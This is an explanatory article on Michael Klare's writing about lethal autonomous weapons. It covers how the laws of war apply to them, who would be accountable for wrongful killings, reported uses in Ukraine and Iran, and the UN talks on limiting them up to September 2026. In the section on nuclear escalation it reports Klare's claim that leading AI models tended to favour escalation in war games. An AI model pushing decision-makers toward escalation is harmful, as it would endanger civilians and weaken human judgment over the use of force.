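# Michael Klare on lethal autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the UN talks on limiting them

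## Who is Michael Klare, and what weapons, laws and talks does he write about?

Michael T. Klare is a US scholar of war and arms control who has written since 2018 about autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone activates them. Critics call them "killer robots". Klare asks whether armies could use such weapons while complying with international humanitarian law (the laws of war), the treaties and customary rules that limit how wars are fought. He also follows diplomats' attempts at the United Nations to agree on limits for these weapons.

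Klare turned to autonomous weapons late in his career. From 1985 to 2018 he was the Five College Professor of Peace and World Security Studies, a joint post at four Massachusetts colleges and the state university at Amherst, according to the author's note in Klare (2023), *Assessing the Dangers*, which also credits him with 15 books. His early books include *American Arms Supermarket* (1984) and *Low-Intensity Warfare* (1988), according to Hampshire College's profile *Michael Klare*. Later books covered oil and other resources, and then the Pentagon's view of climate change. He is now professor emeritus at Hampshire and defense correspondent for the magazine The Nation.

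Klare has published most of his work on autonomous weapons through the Arms Control Association, a Washington organisation that publishes the journal *Arms Control Today*. He is a senior visiting fellow there and secretary of its board, according to its page *Michael Klare*. He wrote a series called "Arms Control Tomorrow", which the Association's executive director conceived. The first article, in December 2018, surveyed new military technologies. The second, in March 2019, was "Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War". Articles on hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and the automation of nuclear command followed, and the series ended in December 2020 with a strategy for slowing all of these down. *Assessing the Dangers* collects the six articles in updated form. Klare writes in its preface that the aim is to "balance the scales" by appraising the likely downsides of technologies whose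 benefits already get plenty of attention. Readers can therefore expect a case for caution from someone who knows the military programmes well, rather than a neutral survey.

Klare also writes news reports for *Arms Control Today*, including some on the UN talks. Unlike his signed analyses, in which he argues his own position, these reports mostly relay what governments and campaigners have said, so a view that appears in them belongs to whoever voiced it.

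### What makes a weapon autonomous

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, Klare (2019) describes an autonomous weapon as having four components: a mobile platform, such as a drone aircraft, ship or ground vehicle; sensors that scan the platform's surroundings; processing systems that classify the objects the sensors detect; and algorithms that direct the platform to attack when it finds an allowable target. People decide in advance which targets are allowable, but no person chooses the particular target the weapon hits. In the 2023 version, Klare adds that the search takes place "within a certain prescribed area".

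Three existing weapons show what Klare counts as fully autonomous. The Phalanx is a US gun, mounted on warships, that can fire by itself when planes or missiles attack the ship. Klare does not count it as fully autonomous, because it cannot search for enemies and a crew is always there to take over. Many air-launched missiles can home in on a plane or a tank, but a person has chosen the target beforehand, and the missile cannot hover while it looks for another. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, can loiter over an area for several hours, search for enemy radars and destroy the ones it finds. In 2019 Klare called it one of the few systems with this ability.

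The four components do not quite explain this sorting, because a Phalanx also has sensors, a means of classifying what they detect and a rule for opening fire, and is mounted on a ship. The Harpy differs in that it searches for targets, which the official definitions do not mention. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive, which Klare quotes, covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets" without further intervention once activated. Read literally, this seems to include a Phalanx in its automatic mode.

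The draft text in the UN talks is equally broad. Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, written in August 2026 by a former member of the US delegation, reports that the text describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the human operating it. After ten years the states had still not agreed on a definition. One difficulty is that an autonomous weapon is a set of capabilities rather than a distinct object like a landmine, and those capabilities may be spread over sensors, software and communications links in different places. States also disagree about whether to include non-lethal weapons.

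Klare addresses the problem of defining autonomy by treating it as a matter of degree. He takes the idea from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, which describes a "spectrum of automation" along which people grant a machine more or less independence for a given task. Klare also quotes the US Army's 2017 strategy for robotic systems, which roughly follows that spectrum from tethered machines to wireless remote control, teleoperation, semi-autonomous functions and finally full autonomy.

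A weapon's place on the spectrum can also depend on its orders. Klare imagines a commander sending out a drone to attack anyone matching a description ("adult male armed with gun"), and drones with orders to fire at their own discretion only if they lose contact with their controllers. In both cases a person launches the aircraft, but no one orders the specific killing.

Klare treats autonomy as a matter of degree because he worries more about the gradual loss of human control than about any single machine. Under the 2012 directive, designers must allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the word "appropriate" leaves room for that level to fall year by year while officials truthfully say that the policy has not changed. In 2023 he gave the example of uncrewed US warships. The first generation was to have space for a small detachment to handle jobs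 such as refuelling at sea, but the Pentagon's research agency was already developing NOMARS (for "no mariners"), a ship with no crew space.

Treating autonomy as a matter of degree makes a ban harder to define, though. The 2023 report's table of "Major U.S. Autonomous Weapons Systems" lists the MQ-9 Reaper and describes it as remotely piloted. A human flies the Reaper and decides when it fires. If "autonomous" covers the Reaper too, a treaty can't rely on that word to separate the weapons it forbids from those it allows.

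The same looseness makes it hard to say how common these weapons are. In 2019 and again in 2023, Klare wrote that for the most part nations had yet to deploy fully autonomous weapons. By August 2026, the former US delegate described "autonomous and AI-enabled systems" as commonly used in armed conflict. Three months later, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that drones able to strike targets independently had been used in some cases but not widely rolled out. These accounts probably conflict less than they appear to, since "AI-enabled" includes many systems that a person still controls.

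### The rules such a weapon would have to meet

Klare's legal argument rests mainly on two rules, distinction and proportionality. The fullest statement of both is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction. The parties to a conflict must always tell civilians apart from combatants, and civilian property apart from military objectives, and they may aim their operations only at military objectives. Under later articles, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

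Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule also applies to states that have not joined the Protocol. In a study of customary humanitarian law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that state practice has made it a customary norm in both civil wars and wars between states.

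Klare's paraphrase is looser. He writes that proportionality requires militaries to use no more force than they need for their objective, while sparing civilians unnecessary damage. The treaty test instead compares expected civilian harm with expected military gain. Suppose the smallest bomb that will stop a sniper would also kill thirty civilians in the building. The attack may be unlawful even though it uses no more force than needed, because stopping one sniper may not justify thirty deaths. This difference matters for machines because choosing the smallest sufficient bomb seems like a calculation an engineer could automate, while deciding what counts as excessive means weighing unlike things, and the Protocol contains no formula for that.

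Article 57 turns both rules into duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. An attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a weapon loiters for hours, the facts may change long after a person last made a decision.

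Article 36 also requires a review before any fighting. A state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, presents this text alongside a 2006 guide to such reviews in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*. The state reviews its own weapon, and Article 36 doesn't provide for an outside inspector or require the state to publish the result. The phrase "some or all" is important for autonomous weapons because a drone that hunts radars might pass for use in an empty desert but not over a city.

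### The Geneva treaty and its expert group

None of these rules mentions autonomy. States that want a rule on autonomy have mostly worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in Geneva in October 1980 that now has 128 parties, according to the United Nations' treaty record. The Convention's main text contains very little about weapons, and the prohibitions are in five separate protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by war. A state can join the Convention without accepting every protocol. In July 2023, UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counted 126 parties to the Convention, but only 109 had accepted the protocol on lasers and 97 the one on leftover explosives. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would likewise bind only the states that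 chose to join it.

The laser protocol is the precedent that supporters of a ban cite most readily. A review conference in Vienna adopted it on 13 October 1995 (Doswald-Beck, *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*), and UNODA describes it as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. The ICRC (2026) cites it to argue that states can and must do the same for autonomous weapons. The protocol shows that the CCW can act early, but its ban is narrow. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with glasses, so armies could give these up and still use other lasers. Autonomy has no such single purpose, and several major powers want it for many uses.

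The other obstacle is how the CCW makes decisions. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol, and a conference to negotiate it must meet if a majority of the parties, numbering at least 18, agrees. The former US delegate writing for Just Security thinks this majority probably exists already. Adopting the protocol is harder. The Convention's text, as printed in the East German law gazette Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984), requires states to adopt additional protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". They adopted the Convention in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. They have decided by consensus ever since, which in the CCW means any single state can block a decision. This veto rests more on custom than on a written rule, but states have so far treated it as binding.

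The talks on autonomous weapons began inside this system in 2013, when the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts to discuss the subject. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, three such meetings followed, one a year from 2014 to 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties replaced them with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Any party may take part, and in practice the group is a meeting of 80 to 100 governments rather than a panel of specialists, with campaigners and academics also attending.

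The wording of the group's mandate determines what it may do. A mandate to discuss ends in a report whose conclusions are not legally binding. A mandate to negotiate commits states to working out the text of an agreement, and if the mandate specifies a protocol, the agreement will be legally binding on those who join it. From 2024 the group's mandate fell between the two. It was to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without specifying the kind of instrument, so the same paragraphs could end up in a treaty or in a voluntary code of conduct.

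Governments take these verbs seriously. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, and the states settled on "elaborate". Even with a mandate to negotiate, any state could still have vetoed the finished text, because it would have needed consensus.

### What a General Assembly resolution can do

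The UN General Assembly offers a way around the veto because it decides by vote, so no state can block a resolution alone. A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full Assembly. But under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on a subject like this one. Voting for a resolution on autonomous weapons therefore places no legal duty on a government, unlike ratifying a treaty. Resolutions can contribute to customary law over time, but only if states behave as the resolutions describe and do so because they believe the law requires it.

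A General Assembly resolution can therefore either set out non-binding commitments itself or start treaty negotiations outside the CCW. Klare raised the first possibility in 2019, when he suggested that a French and German proposal for a political declaration with a code of conduct might take the form of an Assembly resolution. In 2023 he noted that supporters of a ban were exploring the second. Human Rights Watch (2022) had called for such a process, with majority votes on both procedure and substance. The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, but as of August 2026 it had used them to encourage the Geneva group, not to replace it. In a forum with majority voting, states could adopt a treaty over the objections of Russia or the United States, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

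## Why does Klare think autonomous weapons endanger the laws of war?

In his 2019 article, Klare argues that military rivalry will push states to field autonomous weapons before anyone understands them well, and that people will supervise each attack less and less. Machines will then make decisions that the laws of war leave to human judgment, and it may be unclear who is responsible when those decisions are wrong. Separately, Klare warns that fast-moving groups of drones could frighten a nuclear power into launching its missiles.

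### Why armies may field these weapons too early

Klare starts with Sea Hunter, a 132-foot US ship with no permanent crew, which the Navy and the Pentagon's research agency launched in April 2016. They want it to search for enemy submarines for months at a time and report their positions to people elsewhere. Naval analysts believe hundreds of robotic vessels might cost no more than one modern destroyer, and a fleet could lose a dozen of them without much effect on a battle. The US Army similarly wants robots to replace soldiers in its most exposed positions.

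These are reasons to remove the crew, but a crewless ship can still wait for a person's order to fire. Klare argues that competition could lead militaries from crewless weapons to autonomous ones. Each military watches what its rivals are building, and in its haste may hand decisions to machines whose limits it hasn't worked out. He cites the Congressional Research Service, which thought it "possible if not likely" that comparable enemy systems would push the United States into fully autonomous weapons, despite what its officials said about keeping a person involved.

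Klare (2018) had already reported a similar idea in *Army of None*, a review of the book of the same name by Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger. Scharre wrote that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seemed to be the assumption that others might build them, which could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Some opponents of a ban expect a similar shift away from human control. Schmitt and Thurnher, lawyers at the US Naval War College, predicted in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the United States would stop requiring a human decision for every lethal attack, because remote operation takes many people, jamming can cut the link to the operator, and combat may become too fast for humans to follow.

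Ukraine's recent experience fits this forecast. *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), a Czech news report from První zprávy, describes how the Ukrainian defence cluster Brave1 tested guidance systems from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving target more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without its pilot, which helps when jamming cuts the pilot off. Six of the seven passed. Brave1 also said that successful hits using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of 2026. An operator still decides when to switch on the autonomous mode, so humans have not lost all control but are losing it gradually, as Klare described.

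CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and then review it every year to keep pace with AI. Klare feared that officials could stretch the directive's wording, and the yearly reviews also give them a regular chance to change it.

### The covered truck

Klare illustrates the problem of distinction, or telling military targets from civilian ones, with an ordinary pickup truck on which fighters have mounted a weapon under a tarpaulin. He thinks a hardened veteran might tell it from a civilian truck and a robot probably couldn't, but he offers no measurements of how well either would do. His technical evidence is a 2017 experiment in which image-recognition software repeatedly mistook a turtle for a rifle. The experimenters had designed the turtle to deceive the software,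 so the result shows how an enemy might trick a weapon, not how often a weapon would mistake an ordinary truck. Software from 2017 is also a poor guide to what armies can use now.

But even accurate software can flag more civilian trucks than armed ones when few trucks are armed. Suppose that 1,000 covered trucks use a road and 20 of them carry weapons. (These numbers are invented, not Klare's.) If a classifier catches 95% of the armed trucks and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones, it will flag 19 armed trucks and 49 of the 980 civilian trucks. Of the 68 trucks it flags, 72% are civilian.

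The problem is mostly that armed trucks are rare. If half of the 1,000 trucks were armed, as might happen near a front line, the same classifier would flag 475 armed trucks and 25 civilian ones, so only 5% of the flagged trucks would be civilian. If a second sensor with the same error rates checked the original 68 flagged trucks and made independent mistakes, about 18 armed trucks and two or three civilian ones would remain flagged. But a tarpaulin that misleads one camera will probably mislead the next, so the real improvement would be smaller.

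A soldier with the same error rates would also flag 49 civilian trucks. The example therefore supports Klare only if the soldier can do something the weapon can't, such as stopping a truck and lifting the cover.

Schmitt and Thurnher would probably agree that nobody may fire at every flagged truck on this road, but they object to condemning the weapon itself. The law treats a weapon as indiscriminate in itself only if an army could never use it without putting civilians at excessive risk. Even a weapon that can't recognise civilians could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert. They compare it to the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, which were lawful against troops in the desert and unlawful against cities. But an autonomous weapon intended for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell fighters from civilians.

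This reply seems legally right, and the truck example shows only that some uses would be illegal. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which Klare quotes, answers by predicting that armies wouldn't keep to the lawful uses. Defenders of cluster munitions also used to describe lawful attacks in empty deserts, but armies then fired these munitions into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The risk of unlawful use is a reason for states to ban a weapon, but it doesn't show that existing law bans it.

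Schmitt and Thurnher also argue that people make terrible targeting mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, while the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 US fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. These cases show that human control doesn't guarantee a good decision, but they are weaker evidence that a machine would do better, since measuring whether an aircraft is climbing is much easier than judging who is aboard. Human Rights Watch argues that telling a fighter from a civilian often means reading intentions from someone's voice, face or posture.

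If an autonomous weapon did harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, a ban would lead to more deaths. But Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the duty to choose the least harmful means would forbid a commander from using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one could do the job with less harm to civilians and no significant extra risk to its operator.

### The sniper in the tenement

Klare imagines enemy snipers firing from a tenement where civilians live, and suggests that judging whether an attack on the snipers would be proportionate could be an "insurmountable challenge" for robots. Software could help with part of that judgment. Schmitt and Thurnher describe an existing procedure that estimates civilian casualties from a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. They have no doubt that engineers could program something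 similar into an autonomous weapon.

It is harder to weigh that harm against the military advantage, which depends on the state of the battle. Stopping snipers who have pinned down a company is worth more than stopping snipers whose army is about to surrender. Klare paraphrases the rule as "no more force than needed", which omits this comparison and makes his case seem weaker than it is.

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that machines are unlikely to assess military advantage well any time soon, so they propose that people do it beforehand. A commander could set a limit on expected civilian deaths for each kind of target, and the weapon would not fire if the expected deaths exceeded it. They suggest that in intense fighting, accepting one civilian death to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable. With some weapons, the commander could also adjust the limit before launch or by remote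 link during the mission.

Human Rights Watch reply that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the attack, which no programmer can fully foresee. Schmitt and Thurnher partly concede this. They write that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes.

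Much of the disagreement is about how long a human judgment remains valid. A limit that a commander sets ten minutes before an attack on a tank column seems defensible. The same limit seems much less defensible for a drone that circles a city for six hours while families return to their homes. Klare's objection is strongest against weapons that search large, inhabited areas for a long time.

### Who would answer for a wrongful killing?

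Klare asks who would be accountable if a machine unlawfully killed someone, but doesn't answer. Human Rights Watch argues that often nobody would be. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a machine has no such state of mind. The commander did not order the killing and may have been unable to foresee it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable if they knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. But if the machine can't commit a crime, the commander has no crime to prevent or punish. Victims could try to sue, but US law generally shields the government and contractors who built a weapon to its specifications.

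Schmitt and Thurnher think this argument starts from a false premise, because a person always decides how to program the weapon and when to launch it. An operator who sends a weapon that can't recognise civilians into an area full of them has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A commander who ordered the attack, or who knew it was coming and did nothing, is also guilty.

That covers people who knew what the weapon would do, but not a commander who sends a well-tested weapon to a suitable place, where an unknown fault leads it to kill farmers. Human Rights Watch are probably right that no one would be criminally liable. The same can be true when a pilot makes an honest mistake, so the gap already exists. Autonomy could widen it, though, if software made more of the decisions that investigators can now trace to a person.

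### Humanity and public conscience

Klare also presents the argument that only humans have the moral capacity to justify taking a life, so no machine should have that power, however rarely it makes mistakes. Its supporters connect it to the Martens clause, which first appeared in an 1899 Hague Convention. Where no specific rule applies, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Klare misquotes "public conscience" as "human conscience". The word "public" matters because campaigners can cite opinion surveys and government statements as evidence of what the public thinks is right.

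According to Human Rights Watch (2018), the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the Martens Clause as a compromise to end a dispute over how much authority an occupying army should have. Lawyers still disagree about its legal force. Some read it as a reminder that customary law applies in cases treaties don't cover. The jurist Antonio Cassese read it as a guide for interpreting unclear rules. Others treat humanity and public conscience as legal standards in their own right, and only this last reading would make autonomous weapons illegal without a new treaty.

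Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the clause applies only where treaties and custom leave gaps, and that these now cover weapons so thoroughly that it will rarely decide a case. Human Rights Watch see a gap because existing rules apply to autonomous weapons only in general terms. As evidence of public conscience, they cite a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries in which 56% opposed developing and using these weapons. That is a weak basis for declaring a weapon illegal. The clause is a stronger argument for writing new law. Supporters of the ban on blinding lasers invoked it, and states adopted that ban without agreeing that the lasers already broke the core rules of war.

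In his review, Klare retells a story from Scharre's book that shows the appeal of the moral argument. On a ridge at the Afghan-Pakistani border, Scharre and other soldiers watched a girl of five or six herding goats and talking on a radio. They concluded that she was scouting their position for the Taliban. Scharre believed that the rules of war allowed them to kill her, but the soldiers knew it would be wrong and did not even discuss shooting her. If Scharre was right about the law, a machine could have killed her without breaking it.

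A programmer could forbid attacks on anyone the size of a child, and Schmitt and Thurnher mention sensors that would estimate size. It would be much harder to list every case in which a decent soldier would hold back. But soldiers don't always hold back. Schmitt and Thurnher point to Rwanda and the Balkans as places where human emotions led to atrocities, and a robot feels no fear or desire for revenge.

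### Submarines and nuclear escalation

Klare's remaining worry is about nuclear war more than the laws of war. Russia and China rely partly on missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers, which are hard to find and so could survive a US first strike and be used to retaliate. The Pentagon envisions large groups of drone ships and aircraft that would hunt for them. If Russian or Chinese leaders detected such a swarm and feared losing their missiles, Klare argues, they might launch the missiles first. In the 2018 review, he adds that fear of the drones could be enough to prompt a launch, even if the drones were unreliable.

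A drone like Sea Hunter can create this danger just by finding submarines and reporting where they are, without choosing a target or firing a shot. A treaty that kept humans in charge of every attack would therefore leave much of the danger in place. Limits on where states may send such drones might reduce it more.

The Arms Control Association's *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019) prints two letters about Klare's article. In one, the technologist Jonathan Rodriguez complains that Klare left out the "enormous strategic risks" of putting AI in command. Rodriguez argues that states might let such systems decide when to escalate because the systems would outplay human commanders, much as software now beats the best poker players. He contrasts them with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to believe a computer warning of a US nuclear attack. In the other letter,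 the security specialist Lisa Bergstrom calls the article an excellent overview and mostly discusses possible treaties.

The journal printed no reply from Klare alongside the letters. Rodriguez was right about the article, but Klare's review four months earlier had discussed the temptation to give machines more authority over nuclear launches, and a later article in his series covered the automation of nuclear command. The subject has since become central to his work. In *AI Goes to War*, Klare (2026) calls nuclear command the military use of AI "deserving of our greatest concern". He fears that software will misread an attack or offer leaders options that are too escalatory, and writes that leading AI models have tended to favour escalation in war games.

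### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In 2019, Klare judged that very few autonomous weapons were in use. That was reasonable then, but there are now at least two reported cases of such weapons killing people in Ukraine.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report about a Ukrainian test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. A later article in Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the claim to one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and notes that Ukraine's government has not confirmed it.

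There is more evidence for the second case. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. New York Times reporter Andrew E. Kramer wrote that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. According to The Insider, which cites Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, people sent the drone to that gas station and the software picked a target during the final stretch of the flight. Its makers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

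Klare feared a different failure, in which software mistakes a civilian truck for an armed one. Here, people chose a gas station in a city, and then the drone steered badly. On Schmitt and Thurnher's account, whoever sent an experimental weapon there would be responsible for that decision.

Such weapons still appear to be exceptions. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* finds that AI-equipped drones on both sides generally need an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. The Ukrainian reports also don't show whether image recognition is still as easy to fool as Klare thought, because Brave1 tested whether drones could follow a target that a pilot had chosen, not whether they could tell a fighter's truck from a farmer's.

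Klare treats autonomous weapons separately from the AI that has drawn most attention in Gaza and Iran, which recommends targets to people. BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* (2026) states that Israel first used AI targeting at scale in Gaza between 2023 and 2025. The US equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) explains that Maven combines radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications, identifies targets, and suggests which unit should strike them and with which weapons. The US commander in the region has said that humans make the final decisions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*.

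Even so, the laws of war can be undermined. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that the building had once been part of a military base, and that US intelligence maps did not show it had long since become a school. He says AI's role is unclear, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause.

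Klare also cites Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, could make human approval a formality. The pace of US strikes makes this plausible. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or roughly one every 90 seconds. Many officers can review targets at once, so that figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that it was unclear exactly how US forces were using the system.

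## What has Klare reported from the UN talks, and where do they stand?

The expert group in Geneva made little headway in its first years. In 2018 and 2019 its members could not agree to negotiate rules for autonomous weapons, though in 2019 they did agree on 11 non-binding guiding principles. One news report from that period in the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technology* list is headlined "Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW." At a Review Conference in December 2021, the CCW's members again agreed only to continue their discussions, not to start negotiations, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reported. By 2023 supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had also taken the subject to the General Assembly, and most of Klare's news reports since then cover what happened there.

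### The votes of 2023 and 2024

On 22 December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect the views of governments and others and report back the following autumn. Klare (2024), in *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, called the vote "lopsided": 152 states voted in favour, and only Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. He reported 12 abstentions, while other counts give 11. The states in favour were voting for a study, so the result doesn't show that all 152 wanted a treaty.

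Guterres published the study on 6 August 2024. Klare and Liang (2024) report in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* that it summarised the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations, including Klare's own Arms Control Association. Guterres urged states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without "human control or oversight" and that armies could not use lawfully. Read literally, this would not ban a weapon that operated without oversight but that armies could use lawfully. But Guterres also wrote that machines must never target humans autonomously, which suggests a wider ban.

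The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 58 submissions from states or groups of states, and 47 of them (81%) favoured some kind of prohibition or regulation. The count covers only governments that chose to make a submission. Klare and Liang add that China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States still opposed a treaty or were undecided.

The expert group met again three weeks later, from 26 to 30 August. Delegates argued over how to define the weapons and how much human oversight to require. India, Israel, Russia and the United States resisted wording they found too restrictive. Klare and Liang concluded that delegates agreed on very little, and they quoted Brazil's complaint that consensus "should not be an excuse" for delay.

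They did not mention the draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced that week, which he called a "rolling text" and revised as states commented. In September 2026 he told a preparatory meeting that the draft had guided the group's work for the rest of its mandate, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. So the August 2024 session probably mattered more than it seemed to at the time.

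The next General Assembly resolution, 79/62, passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The vote figures in Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) match the official record. The resolution created two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, which non-governmental organisations could also attend. Stop Killer Robots called this a "small step". Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian disarmament official who helped lead work on the resolution, regretted that states had authorised only two days and had not focused more explicitly on drafting rules.

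Klare doesn't say how each country voted. According to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. India had moved from opposition to abstention, and Mali from opposition to support. China, Israel, Ukraine, Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also abstained. The record doesn't include reasons, but the last six all have cause to fear Russia's army and may not want to give up weapons that could help them resist it.

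The United States and Austria both voted yes. Earlier that year, Klare had described a contest between an American camp that wanted voluntary rules and an Austrian camp that wanted binding ones. This fairly described what the two governments ultimately wanted, but it left out countries that feel threatened and are wary of both.

### Three resolutions in autumn 2025

A year later the Assembly's First Committee voted on three resolutions about AI and weapons. One continued the series on autonomous weapons and pressed states to finish their work in Geneva by the 2026 Review Conference. AI Directory, a news aggregator, reports that 156 countries supported it in the General Assembly in November 2025. This was probably the First Committee vote, since the full Assembly votes on these drafts in December.

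*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) covers the other two resolutions. The first dealt with military AI in general and authorised a three-day meeting of states in 2026. It passed the committee on 6 November by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The second asked nuclear powers to make sure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. It had much less support, passing by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

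Klare noted that the United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against this one. The US delegation said that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. Klare connected the US position with President Trump's talk of a race for dominance in AI and with technology executives' hostility to international controls. The connection with Trump's talk is plausible, but Klare named no executives and didn't show that they influenced the vote.

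The meeting took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that delegates heard about targeting systems such as Maven, which US forces had used in Iran. Many warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgment. The delegates considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's delegate rejected any binding measure. Most participants thought more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states prepare options for the Assembly's autumn session.

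This meeting was separate from the expert group, and nobody there was drafting rules. Its subject was also wider than autonomous weapons. A ban on AI in targeting would affect Maven, but a treaty on autonomous weapons might not, because officers approve the strikes.

### Whose arguments reach Klare's readers

Klare makes clear in two of his 2024 reports that Kmentt was an organiser. In the first, Kmentt was preparing Austria's conference on autonomous weapons, and in the second he was working on the Assembly resolution. Klare also quotes Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, in the first report, where she defends voluntary measures. In the second he quotes only Kmentt, Stop Killer Robots and the resolution itself, and includes nothing from the three governments that voted no.

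Klare often says that Russia or India opposes binding rules but doesn't explain why. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Russia argued that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, that nobody has made a convincing case for more restrictions, and that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It accepts that humans should control them but wants each state to decide how. India said that countries face different security conditions and warned against stigmatising new technology or creating parallel sets of rules in different forums.

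One can doubt these arguments, especially when Russia makes them, since its forces reportedly sent an experimental AI-guided drone to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. But the first argument is close to one Schmitt and Thurnher make, and Klare took the legal dispute seriously in his 2019 article. His news reports show how many states are worried more clearly than they show what might persuade the others, which can block any agreement in Geneva.

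### What the expert group agreed on 4 September 2026

Support for moving to negotiations grew while the group revised its rolling text. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus.

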